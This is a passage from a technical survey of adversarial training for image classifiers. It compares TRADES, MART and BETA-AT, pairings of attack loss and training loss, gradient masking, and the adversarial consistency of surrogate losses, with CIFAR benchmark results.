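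Some of the accuracy lost by training against several norms is avoidable. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaging the l-infinity and l2 losses lowered l-infinity accuracy by 4.9 points and raised l2 accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with l-infinity training alone. Their own method was more accurate than l-infinity training alone in both norms and on clean images, where it reached 86.9% compared with 84.3%. Some of this improvement may come from averaging the weights, which reduces robust overfitting even in single-norm training.

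## Using one loss to attack and another to train

Most of the methods so far used cross-entropy both to find each perturbation and to update the model on it. The general objective in Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, allows a different loss for each purpose:

$$\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L_{\min}(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i), \qquad \delta_i = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L_{\max}(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i).$$

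Changing the losses does not change the attack budget, but the attack may pick a different point in the ball, and the model may learn something different from that point. Below, $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the model assigns to an input $x$, $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct label, and $x' = x+\delta$ is the perturbed input.

### TRADES

The best-known recipe is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. In its usual form, the loss on one example is

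$$-\ln p_y(x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The cross-entropy term uses only the clean input. The attack maximises the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions and does not use the label. *SORA* (2026) still uses this form as a baseline, with ten PGD steps and $\beta = 6$ on CIFAR-10, as Zhang and colleagues recommended.

The two terms come from a way of splitting the robust error, which is easiest to see with two classes. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of a score $f(x)$. An input adds to the robust error if some $x'$ in its ball has $y f(x') \le 0$. If the model already misclassifies the clean input, then $x$ itself is such a point. The share of these inputs is the natural error. If the model classifies the clean input correctly, $f(x)$ has the same sign as $y$, so the condition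 becomes $f(x) f(x') \le 0$, which means that the ball reaches the decision boundary. The share of these inputs is the boundary error. Every robust error falls into exactly one of the two groups, so

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

A perturbation moves a correctly classified input across the decision boundary exactly when the model's predictions for the clean and perturbed inputs differ. TRADES can therefore leave the label out of its KL term.

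Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the two errors conflict completely. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a natural error of 0% and a boundary error of 100%, so an attacker can always succeed. A classifier that always predicts the same label has a natural error of 50% and a boundary error of 0%.

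Both errors are counts, so training needs surrogates for them. For two classes and a classification-calibrated loss $\varphi$ that is non-negative and at least 1 at zero, Zhang and colleagues proved that

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} - R^*_{\mathrm{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi - R_\varphi^*\big) + \mathbb E \max_{x'} \varphi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big).$$

Here $R_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is the robust error, $R_\varphi$ is the expected surrogate loss on clean inputs, and stars mark the lowest values any classifier can reach. The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess surrogate loss into excess error. For training, the paper drops $\psi^{-1}$, relies on $\lambda$ to compensate, and switches to a multi-class loss. It calls these steps heuristics, so the theorem doesn't cover the multi-class KL version.

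The multi-class formula of Zhang and colleagues uses the cross-entropy between the two predictions, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction. The entropy does not depend on $x'$, so maximizing either one over $x'$ gives the same attack. The training update differs, because the cross-entropy also rewards confident clean predictions. Papers also differ in the order of the two predictions inside the divergence, and Zhang and colleagues allow either order.

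The weight $\beta = 1/\lambda$ controls the tradeoff between robust and clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD rose from 26.5% to 44.7% and then 50.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% and then 81.7%.

### What the KL attack finds

The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean input, so PGD would never move from there. TRADES therefore starts the attack from the clean input plus a little random noise.

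The attack can also end at a harmless point. As *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) explains, it looks for the largest change in the prediction, which need not be the most damaging one. Suppose a model gives the correct class of a two-class problem a probability of 0.60 on the clean image, and the ball contains two other points:

| Perturbed point | Probability of the correct class | KL divergence from the clean prediction | Cross-entropy |
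|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.556 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.80 |

A KL attack selects A, where the model is more certain of the right answer, while a cross-entropy attack selects B, where the model is wrong.

TRADES is still a proper min-max problem. The clean cross-entropy doesn't depend on $x'$, so an attack that maximises the KL term also maximises the full training loss.

### MART

MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) does separate the two losses. It comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020). Its attack maximises ordinary cross-entropy at the perturbed input, and its update minimises

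$$-\ln p_y(x') \;-\; \ln\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y} p_k(x')\Big) \;+\; \lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The first two terms make up the boosted cross-entropy, which adds a penalty for the most probable wrong class. If the correct class has a probability of 0.6 under attack and one wrong class has the other 0.4, the added penalty is 0.51. If four wrong classes have 0.1 each, the penalty is 0.11, although the ordinary cross-entropy is the same in both cases.

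MART's factor $1-p_y(x)$ puts most of the KL penalty on images that the model gets wrong, or nearly wrong, before any attack. An image whose correct class has a clean probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and one with a clean probability of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.7, whereas TRADES weights both equally. For a clean prediction of (0.9, 0.1) and a perturbed one of (0.6, 0.4), where the first class is correct, the KL divergence is 0.226. The TRADES loss with $\beta = 6$ is then 0.105 + 1.358 = 1.46, and the MART loss with $\lambda = 5$ is 1.022 + 0.113 = 1.13. The KL term makes up about 93% of the TRADES loss but only 10% of the MART loss, the rest of which is boosted cross-entropy.

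### Crossing three attack losses with two training losses

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, tested the choice of attack loss separately from the choice of training loss. They trained a WideResNet-28-10, a fairly large image network, on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The update used either standard cross-entropy on the perturbed image or the TRADES loss. The ten-step training attack maximised cross-entropy, KL divergence or the margin loss,

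$$\max_{k\ne y} z_k(x') - z_y(x'),$$

where $z_k$ is the model's raw score for class $k$ before it converts scores into probabilities. The margin loss is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded, and an earlier study had found that it makes attacks converge faster.

Gowal and colleagues trained two models for each combination, using separate validation images for early stopping and to choose the better model for testing. In the table, "PGD" is a 40-step attack on the margin loss. "Strong" is a sequence of longer attacks with restarts, taken from AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, which attacks towards each wrong class in turn. The last three columns are for models that also trained on 500,000 unlabelled images, which an ordinary classifier labelled.

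| Training loss | Attack loss | Strong | PGD | Clean | Strong, extra data | PGD, extra data | Clean, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 50.80% | 53.87% | 84.85% | 58.41% | 61.46% | 90.93% |
| Standard | KL | 48.53% | 50.67% | 88.21% | 56.89% | 59.49% | 91.86% |
| Standard | Margin | 48.79% | 54.72% | 85.12% | 55.18% | 61.53% | 90.01% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 52.76% | 54.19% | 83.01% | 58.98% | 61.25% | 89.12% |
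| TRADES | KL | 51.91% | 53.85% | 82.74% | 59.45% | 61.11% | 88.36% |
| TRADES | Margin | 51.28% | 54.47% | 81.60% | 57.82% | 61.37% | 86.88% |

With every attack loss, the TRADES update gave higher accuracy under the strong attacks but lower clean accuracy than the standard update. This partly contradicts Rice, Wong and Kolter's conclusion that plain PGD training with early stopping matches TRADES. When both had early stopping, TRADES was ahead by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 1.0 point with the extra data.

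The best attack loss for the TRADES update is less clear. When training used only CIFAR-10, attacking with cross-entropy beat attacking with KL by 0.85 points, although Danskin's theorem no longer justifies the update when the attack and training losses differ. With the extra data, KL was ahead by 0.47 points. Strong accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points across ten runs of standard training, so a half-point difference between single models is weak evidence.

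Using a KL attack with the standard update raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points and lowered strong accuracy by 2.3. We would expect this if KL attacks sometimes end at harmless points like A above, since training on such points resembles training on clean images.

MART's accuracy under the strong attacks was 51.93% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone, level with TRADES. With the extra data it rose to 58.25%, but this was slightly below standard training. A much larger MART network scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD but only 60.63% under the strong attacks.

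### Gradient masking

A ten-point drop like that suggests gradient masking, in which attacks fail because the gradients they follow are misleading or too small to use. Perturbations that fool the model still exist inside the ball, and a different search can find them. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST network, whose first layer ignored small pixel values, is a clear example.

In Gowal and colleagues' table, the model trained with a margin attack and the standard update shows the most masking. On CIFAR-10 alone, it had the highest PGD accuracy of the six models but the second lowest accuracy under strong attack, a gap of 5.9 points between the two. With the extra data, it had the highest PGD accuracy and the lowest accuracy under strong attack, a gap of 6.35 points. For the model trained with a cross-entropy attack and the standard update, the gap was about 3 points in both settings.

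A likely reason is that the margin loss uses only two of the model's scores. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.50 and two wrong classes have 0.26 and 0.24. The cross-entropy gradient raises the scores of both wrong classes by similar amounts. The margin gradient raises only the score of the class at 0.26, and switches abruptly to the other class if that class overtakes it. A ten-step search can easily miss a perturbation that leads to the other class. The standard update then reduces the loss at the point the search returned, so the model can lower its training loss by making the search fail. The TRADES update compares whole lists of probabilities, which makes this harder, and its drop with margin attacks was only 3.2 to 3.6 points.

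Some of the measured drop may have a simpler explanation, which is that the PGD test used the same margin loss as the training attack and so favoured models that had learned to resist that particular search. The strong attacks also all relied on gradients, so a model with more thoroughly masked gradients could be less robust than the table shows.

### TRADES can mask gradients too

Later work challenges the idea that the TRADES update protects against gradient masking. TRADES resembles adversarial logit pairing, which attacks with cross-entropy and penalises the distance between the clean and perturbed scores. Researchers abandoned logit pairing after finding that it could mask gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether TRADES has the same fault.

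They trained ResNet-18 networks repeatedly with different random seeds. They classed a run as unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack, a gradient-free search, by at least 8 points. An attacker with gradients has more information, so a gradient-free attack should not do much better. With a batch size of 256, the numbers of unstable runs were:

| $\beta$ | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
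|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 of 6 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

Smaller batches and higher learning rates made masking more common. At a batch size of 128, all ten CIFAR-100 runs with $\beta = 3$ were unstable, and so was one of the ten with $\beta = 6$. Lowering the learning rate during training, as most people do, removed the problem at $\beta = 3$ but not at $\beta = 1$, where accuracy averaged 28.8% under PGD but 4.8% under AutoAttack.

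The unstable runs look better under PGD. On CIFAR-100 with $\beta = 3$, the averages were:

| Runs | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 53.4% | 24.4% | 20.1% |
| Unstable | 54.2% | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Unstable seeds, with Li and colleagues' repair | 52.9% | 24.5% | 20.0% |

Anyone who picked a model by its PGD accuracy would therefore tend to pick one that masks gradients.

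Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the KL term. The attack and the update both use the difference between two predictions, so the model can reduce the loss by reaching a region where gradients no longer lead to large differences. In some epochs of an unstable run, the model classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, so the KL attack was evidently finding points that helped the model, as in the example with points A and B.

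The repair measures how far each attack stops from a point where no small move within the ball would raise the loss. When this value exceeds a threshold, the repair adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, which moves the model out of the region. Some runs recovered without the added noise.

These results are compatible with Gowal and colleagues' table, since CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and runs with a larger $\beta$ were stable on it. But the benefit Gowal and colleagues found from the TRADES update may not hold when $\beta$ is small or there are many classes.

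In Lee and colleagues' more recent measurements, TRADES also outperformed standard training. Under AutoAttack, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES reached 47.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.1% for standard training. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 22.0% and 18.9%. The CIFAR-10 gap probably overstates the advantage of TRADES, because Croce and Hein's standard ResNet-18 had 48.1% accuracy under l-infinity attacks. Robust overfitting may have lowered the score of Lee and colleagues' standard model.

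### Replacing KL with a squared distance

*Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022) points out that standard training and TRADES both minimise a KL divergence, which belongs to a family called Bregman divergences. Squared Euclidean distance belongs to the same family, and *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) argues for using it instead.

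Pang and colleagues start from a flaw in the usual definition of robust error, which applies the label of the clean image to the whole ball. If the true class probabilities $P(x)$ change within the ball, even a model that reproduces them perfectly has a positive robust loss, and training pushes it to be flatter than the truth. Their alternative is the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, which compares each prediction with the true probabilities at the same point:

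$$\max_{x'} D\big(P(x'),\, p(x')\big).$$

A perfect model scores zero. But nobody knows $P(x')$ at perturbed points, so training can't use this quantity directly. If $D$ satisfies the triangle inequality, however, then

$$\Big|\max_{x'} D\big(P(x'),p(x')\big) - \max_{x'} D\big(P(x),p(x')\big)\Big| \;\le\; \max_{x'} D\big(P(x),P(x')\big).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the model. Training with the clean label therefore controls the self-consistent error up to a constant.

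KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The divergence from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) is 1.76, but the two steps through (0.5, 0.5) add up to only 0.37 + 0.51 = 0.88. Euclidean distance satisfies the inequality. The squared distance used in training does not, but because $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$, it is at most twice the sum of the squared distances through any intermediate point. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities is also never more than 2, whereas KL has no upper limit, so a few badly misjudged images influence the update less when training uses squared distance.

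The constant in the bound is small if perturbations rarely change what an image shows, which is presumably true of most CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The usual definition also does little harm in that case, so the argument matters more for larger perturbation budgets. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) cites work that found that large perturbations may change an image's true category.

KL is still in use, and *D2R* (2025) combines it with squared distance to train a target model with the help of a guide model. The paper's reasoning is that squared error measures the overall deviation but lacks precision, while KL is very sensitive to small changes in probability. For example, if the probability of one of two classes changes from 0.01 to 0.001, the KL divergence is 0.014 and the squared distance is 0.00016.

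### Decoupling the KL loss

*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui and colleagues, 2023) keeps KL but changes its gradient. Its successor, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, which they revised in June 2026, develops the same analysis. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the raw scores for the clean and perturbed images. The gradients of $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\|p(x'))$ are

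$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z'_j} = p_j(x') - p_j(x), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k p_j(x)\,p_k(x)\,\big[(z_j-z_k)-(z'_j-z'_k)\big].$$

KL's gradient with respect to the perturbed scores matches that of a cross-entropy loss with the clean prediction as its target. Its gradient with respect to the clean scores matches that of a squared error between score differences, with each pair of classes weighted by $p_j(x)\,p_k(x)$. KL therefore produces the same gradients as the sum of these two losses.

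For a clean prediction of (0.9, 0.1) and a perturbed one of (0.6, 0.4), the gradient of the KL term with respect to the correct class's score is −0.30 on the perturbed image and +0.16 on the clean one. A gradient descent step therefore makes the model more confident on attacked images but less confident on clean ones, which probably contributes to TRADES's loss of clean accuracy.

Cui and colleagues make three changes:

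1. They let the squared-error part act on the perturbed scores as well as the clean ones.
2. They raise the weights to the power 0.4, which makes them more even. At clean probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99, the ordinary weights are 0.09 and 0.0099, a ratio of 9 to 1. The new weights are 0.38 and 0.16, a ratio of 2.4 to 1.
3. They calculate the weights from class averages, because a prediction for a single hard image may be badly wrong.

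On CIFAR-100, adding the changes one at a time gave:

| Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled form, equivalent to KL | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| With squared error acting on both sets of scores | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| With more even weights | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| With weights from class averages | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The first two rows should be equal in theory, so their difference roughly indicates the noise. Letting the squared error act on both sets of scores made no clear difference. The more even weights account for most of the gain in robustness. The full loss improved clean accuracy by 2.9 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.6.

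The gains over strong methods are smaller. Lee and colleagues report results for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with the 2023 version of the decoupled loss and for BDM-AT, which trains on images from a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy was 67.73% with the decoupled loss and 67.31% with BDM-AT. On CIFAR-100, it was 39.18% and 38.83%, though BDM-AT was slightly more accurate under PGD. Cui and colleagues say their newer loss sets a record on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models.

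### Choosing the two losses

For robustness in a single norm, TRADES with $\beta$ near 6 is a sensible default. Its attack can use either KL or cross-entropy, since neither was better in both of Gowal and colleagues' settings. A smaller $\beta$ keeps more clean accuracy but risks gradient masking when there are a hundred or more classes. The margin loss is useful for testing a model but a poor choice for the training attack, especially with the standard update.

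Standard adversarial training with a slightly larger perturbation budget is a good alternative to TRADES when clean accuracy matters more. When Gowal and colleagues trained at 9.6/255 and tested at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training reached 51.81% robust accuracy and 83.60% clean accuracy, compared with 51.91% and 82.74% for TRADES. With the extra data, TRADES still led by 0.7 points in robust accuracy.

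Averaging the model's weights during training is worth trying before a new loss. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 alone, it added 1.4 points to standard training, slightly more than switching to TRADES did. The generalised KL loss is the most promising replacement for plain KL, although the evidence for its larger gains comes from its developers. Whichever losses are used, PGD accuracy alone is an unreliable basis for selecting the final model, because Li and colleagues' unstable runs scored highest on it.

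## What is guaranteed when the attacker and the model optimise different losses

Experiments alone don't settle whether the attack and the update should share a loss. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue on theoretical grounds that they should not. Standard adversarial training is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss: the attack raises the cross-entropy and the update lowers it. But the aim on both sides concerns classification errors, and cross-entropy replaces errors only because it is an upper bound on them. (With natural logarithms, it must first be divided by $\ln 2 = 0.693$, because a model can make an error at a cross-entropy just above that value.)

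An upper bound on the number of errors is useful for training the model, since a low bound guarantees few errors, but it is much less useful to the attacker, since the bound can be high even when the model makes no errors.

### How a cross-entropy attack can miss an error

Suppose an attacker can move an image with three possible classes to either of two points, and the first class is correct:

| Perturbed point | Class probabilities | Prediction | Cross-entropy | Largest wrong score minus correct score |
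|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.275, 0.275 | Correct | 0.80 | −0.49 |
| B | 0.48, 0.50, 0.02 | Wrong | 0.73 | 0.04 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A, which the model still classifies correctly, and misses the error at B. The correct class has a lower probability at A than at B, but the two wrong classes split the rest evenly, so neither overtakes it.

With $K$ classes, an error is possible once the probability of the correct class falls to 1/2 and certain once it falls below $1/K$. These probabilities correspond to cross-entropies of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and $\ln K$, which is about 2.30 for ten classes and 4.61 for a hundred. A loss between the two values does not determine whether the prediction is wrong. With two classes the values are equal, so an exact cross-entropy attack finds an error whenever one exists. Robey and colleagues' objection therefore applies only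 to problems with three or more classes.

Robey and colleagues also construct an example with a linear classifier whose scores for three classes are $(-x_2, -x_1, x_1)$. The input is $(0, -1)$, the first class is correct, and the attack has an l2 budget of 0.8. The cross-entropy reaches its maximum of 0.97 at $(0, -0.2)$, where the scores are $(0.2, 0, 0)$ and the prediction is still correct. Moving diagonally to $(0.57, -0.43)$ gives scores of about $(0.43, -0.57, 0.57)$, so the model chooses the third class, but the cross-entropy there is only 0.92. More searching would not help an attack that maximises cross-entropy, because the true maximum is at a correctly classified point.

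### The bilevel objective

Their solution is to give the attacker the margin loss that Gowal and colleagues tested, while the model keeps cross-entropy:

$$\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i^*,y_i), \qquad \delta_i^* \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \max_{k\ne y_i}\big[z_k(x_i+\delta)-z_{y_i}(x_i+\delta)\big].$$

When the attacker and the model optimise different losses, adversarial training is a bilevel problem, meaning that the solution of one optimisation problem enters the objective of another. The attacker maximises the margin, defined here as the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. If the largest margin in the perturbation ball is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error, and if it is negative, no perturbation in the ball does. The attacker can therefore maximise classification error exactly by maximising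 the margin, which has useful gradients.

Robey and colleagues also claim that training on cross-entropy attacks guarantees no improvement in robustness. This goes too far. Write $\delta^*$ for the exact margin attack on an input. Then

$$\mathbb 1\big[\text{some allowed perturbation causes an error}\big] \;\le\; \frac{L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)}{\ln 2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\ln 2}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

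where the left-hand side is 1 if such a perturbation exists and 0 otherwise. The first inequality holds because $\delta^*$ causes an error if any perturbation does, and the second because no perturbation exceeds the maximum. A low worst-case cross-entropy therefore does guarantee a low robust error, provided that the attack finds the true maximum.

The bilevel objective gives a tighter bound, 1.06 instead of 1.15 for the image with points A and B. In standard training, the attack switches to B once the updates have lowered the cross-entropy at A below 0.73. The bilevel objective corrects B first, which may matter when training time or network capacity is limited.

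### BETA

The largest margin switches abruptly from one wrong class to another, which makes it awkward to maximise directly. Robey and colleagues' algorithm, the best targeted attack or BETA, avoids this by searching for each wrong class separately:

1. Start a separate perturbation for each wrong class $k$.
2. Compute the gradient of $z_k - z_y$ with respect to that perturbation.
3. Take a step with a standard optimiser such as Adam or RMSprop, and project the result back onto the ball and the valid pixel range.
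4. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.
5. Keep the perturbation with the largest margin.

Adversarial training with BETA (BETA-AT) then updates the model on the cross-entropy at that perturbation. A ten-step BETA attack takes 90 gradient computations per image with ten classes and 990 with a hundred, compared with 10 for PGD. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that BETA-AT takes significantly more computation than PGD training or TRADES.

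BETA-AT trains on only one of the perturbations it computes. A smoothed variant trains on all of them, with weights proportional to $e^{\mu m_k}$, where $m_k$ is the margin reached by the search for class $k$. If two searches reach margins of 0.5 and 0.3, their weights are 0.55 and 0.45 at $\mu = 1$, and 0.88 and 0.12 at $\mu = 10$. Perturbations with equal margins get equal weights, which may reduce the problem Latorre et al. found when training uses only one of several tied perturbations.

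### Results on robust overfitting

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. They tested the checkpoint that did best on validation images and the final checkpoint. APGD, which is part of AutoAttack, is a gradient search with an adaptive step size.

| Training | Clean, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
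| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 48.41% | 41.55% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.02% | 43.94% | 42.56% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

Robust overfitting almost disappeared with BETA-AT. Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy under 40-step PGD fell by 6.5 points for PGD training and by 0.2 points for ten-step BETA-AT. Under APGD, the drops were 1.7 and 0.2 points. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the last checkpoints from PGD training and MART were more accurate under APGD than under PGD, although APGD should be the stronger attack.

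Early stopping removes most of BETA-AT's advantage. Among the best checkpoints, 20-step BETA-AT was only 0.3 points more accurate than MART under APGD, and its attacks used 18 times as many gradient computations. Its clean accuracy was 3.3 points higher. With ten steps, BETA-AT matched PGD training under APGD and was 1.7 points more accurate on clean images.

Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of attacking with the wrong loss. Tsilivis and colleagues had earlier observed robust overfitting in networks that distinguished only the digits 2 and 7, which counts against this as a complete explanation. With two classes, cross-entropy rises whenever the margin loss rises, so the two losses have the same maxima and the mismatch that BETA corrects does not exist. Separate searches for each class might still reduce overfitting for another reason, such as exposing the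 model to stronger or more varied perturbations.

### BETA as a test of other models

BETA can also measure the robustness of models trained by other methods. Robey and colleagues ran it for 30 steps, without restarts, on nine leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. The models' accuracies under BETA differed from those under AutoAttack by 0.03 to 0.17 points, and BETA was about five times faster on average.

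This supports attacking every wrong class, though the idea wasn't new. APGD-T, a targeted search already included in AutoAttack, also ran for 30 steps and left accuracy equal to or lower than BETA's on all nine models. BETA's advantage is that it needs only an ordinary optimiser. AutoAttack still found slightly more errors on every model, and it also includes a gradient-free search, which BETA lacks.

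### What the model's update loses

Danskin's theorem doesn't cover BETA-AT's update, because the attack and the update use different losses. If $\delta^*(\theta)$ changes smoothly with the parameters, the true gradient of the model's objective is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}L\big(\theta,\delta^*(\theta)\big) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} + \left(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta}.$$

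When $\delta^*$ maximises $L$ itself, small changes in $\delta^*$ have no first-order effect on $L$, so the second term vanishes. Otherwise the second term can outweigh the first, and because BETA-AT leaves it out, even a very small update can raise the loss that the bilevel objective is supposed to minimise.

The attack can also switch abruptly from one point to another, which makes the training loss jump. Suppose the updates raise the model's confidence at point B and leave point A unchanged. The cross-entropy at B falls from 0.73 to 0.50, and the margin there reaches −0.49, the same as at A. The attack then switches to A, and the loss jumps to 0.80. The standard worst-case loss cannot jump like this, because the maximum of a continuous function over a fixed ball changes continuously with the parameters.

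The jump is harmless in this case because the model no longer makes an error at either point, although its training loss is higher than at the start. But a rise in the loss could also mean that training has gone wrong, and we can't tell which has happened from the loss alone. Robey and colleagues' guarantee covers what an exact attack finds and what a low loss implies, but not whether the updates will reach a low loss. They point to work by Mianjy and Arora, which focuses on the two-class case and gives convergence guarantees for a related objective.

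Pairing a margin attack with a cross-entropy update also produced the clearest signs of gradient masking in Gowal and colleagues' experiments. Their attack made a single search, whereas BETA searches separately for each wrong class and then compares the results, so it is less likely to miss a misclassification into a class that initially scored below other wrong classes. With BETA, a model cannot lower its loss merely by diverting the search from one wrong class to another.

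The model could still lower its loss by masking the gradients for all the wrong classes. For the best checkpoints, the drop from 40-step PGD to APGD was 0.9 points with ten-step BETA-AT and 3.9 points with 20 steps, compared with 1.6 for PGD training and 4.4 for TRADES. These figures show no particular sign of masking, but every attack in the comparison relied on gradients, so a gradient-free attack on a BETA-AT model would be a better test. Gowal and colleagues used larger networks and longer attacks, so the experiments do not show how much of the difference comes from the separate searches.

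### When minimising a surrogate also minimises robust error

Even with a perfect attack, training that reaches the lowest possible worst-case surrogate loss might not produce a classifier with the lowest possible robust error. A surrogate is consistent if, for every sequence of classifiers, the error rate approaches its minimum whenever the expected surrogate loss does. It is adversarially consistent if the same holds for the robust error and the worst-case surrogate loss.

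The theory mostly covers two classes and assumes exact attacks, a known data distribution and a model that can represent any function. The loss has the form $\varphi(y f(x))$, where $f(x)$ is the model's score and $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Without an attacker, a convex loss is consistent exactly when its slope at zero is negative, as it is for the logistic loss (two-class cross-entropy). *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) showed that no convex loss of this form is adversarially consistent for every distribution.

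Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, give a short example. Both classes have the same uniform distribution over a ball of radius $R$, and the attack budget is $2R$, so the attacker can move any input to any other. A classifier that always predicts the same label has a robust error of 50%, which is the best possible. Now take the scores

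$$f_n(x) = \begin{cases} 1/n & \text{at the centre},\\ -1/n & \text{everywhere else.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker can move a positive input to a point with a negative score, and a negative input to the centre. Every attack succeeds, so the robust error is 100%. Yet the worst-case logistic loss is 0.744 for $n = 10$ and 0.698 for $n = 100$, and it approaches the minimum of 0.693 as $n$ grows. Training could therefore get arbitrarily close to the minimum loss while making twice as many errors as necessary.

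When both labels are equally likely at a point, the logistic loss is lowest at a score of zero. Without an attacker, the sign of a score near zero doesn't matter there, since either prediction is wrong half the time. Under attack, mixed signs within the ball are worse than a constant sign, but the logistic loss barely penalises them when all the scores are small.

BETA has the same problem. With two classes, its margin attack picks the same points as a cross-entropy attack, so on this distribution its objective approaches its minimum while the robust error stays at 100%. Robey and colleagues leave the consistency of BETA to future work.

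### Losses that are always consistent

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that a non-negative, continuous and non-increasing loss that tends to zero for large scores is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if

$$\inf_\alpha \frac{\varphi(\alpha)+\varphi(-\alpha)}{2} \;<\; \varphi(0).$$

When the labels are equally likely, such a loss makes a definite prediction cheaper than a score of zero. A convex loss always fails, because convexity makes the average of $\varphi(\alpha)$ and $\varphi(-\alpha)$ at least $\varphi(0)$. Some common losses compare as follows:

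| Loss | Formula | Value at zero | Lowest average | Always adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{-\alpha})$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-\alpha)$ | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{\alpha})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{\alpha-1})$ | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |
| $\rho$-margin | $\min(1,\max(0,1-\alpha/\rho))$ | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

For the $\rho$-margin loss, they also proved that the gap between a classifier's robust error and the lowest possible robust error is no larger than the gap between its worst-case loss and the lowest possible worst-case loss. For example, if the worst-case loss is within 0.03 of its minimum, the robust error is within 3 percentage points of its minimum. This holds because the loss is never below the error count, and the two have the same minimum.

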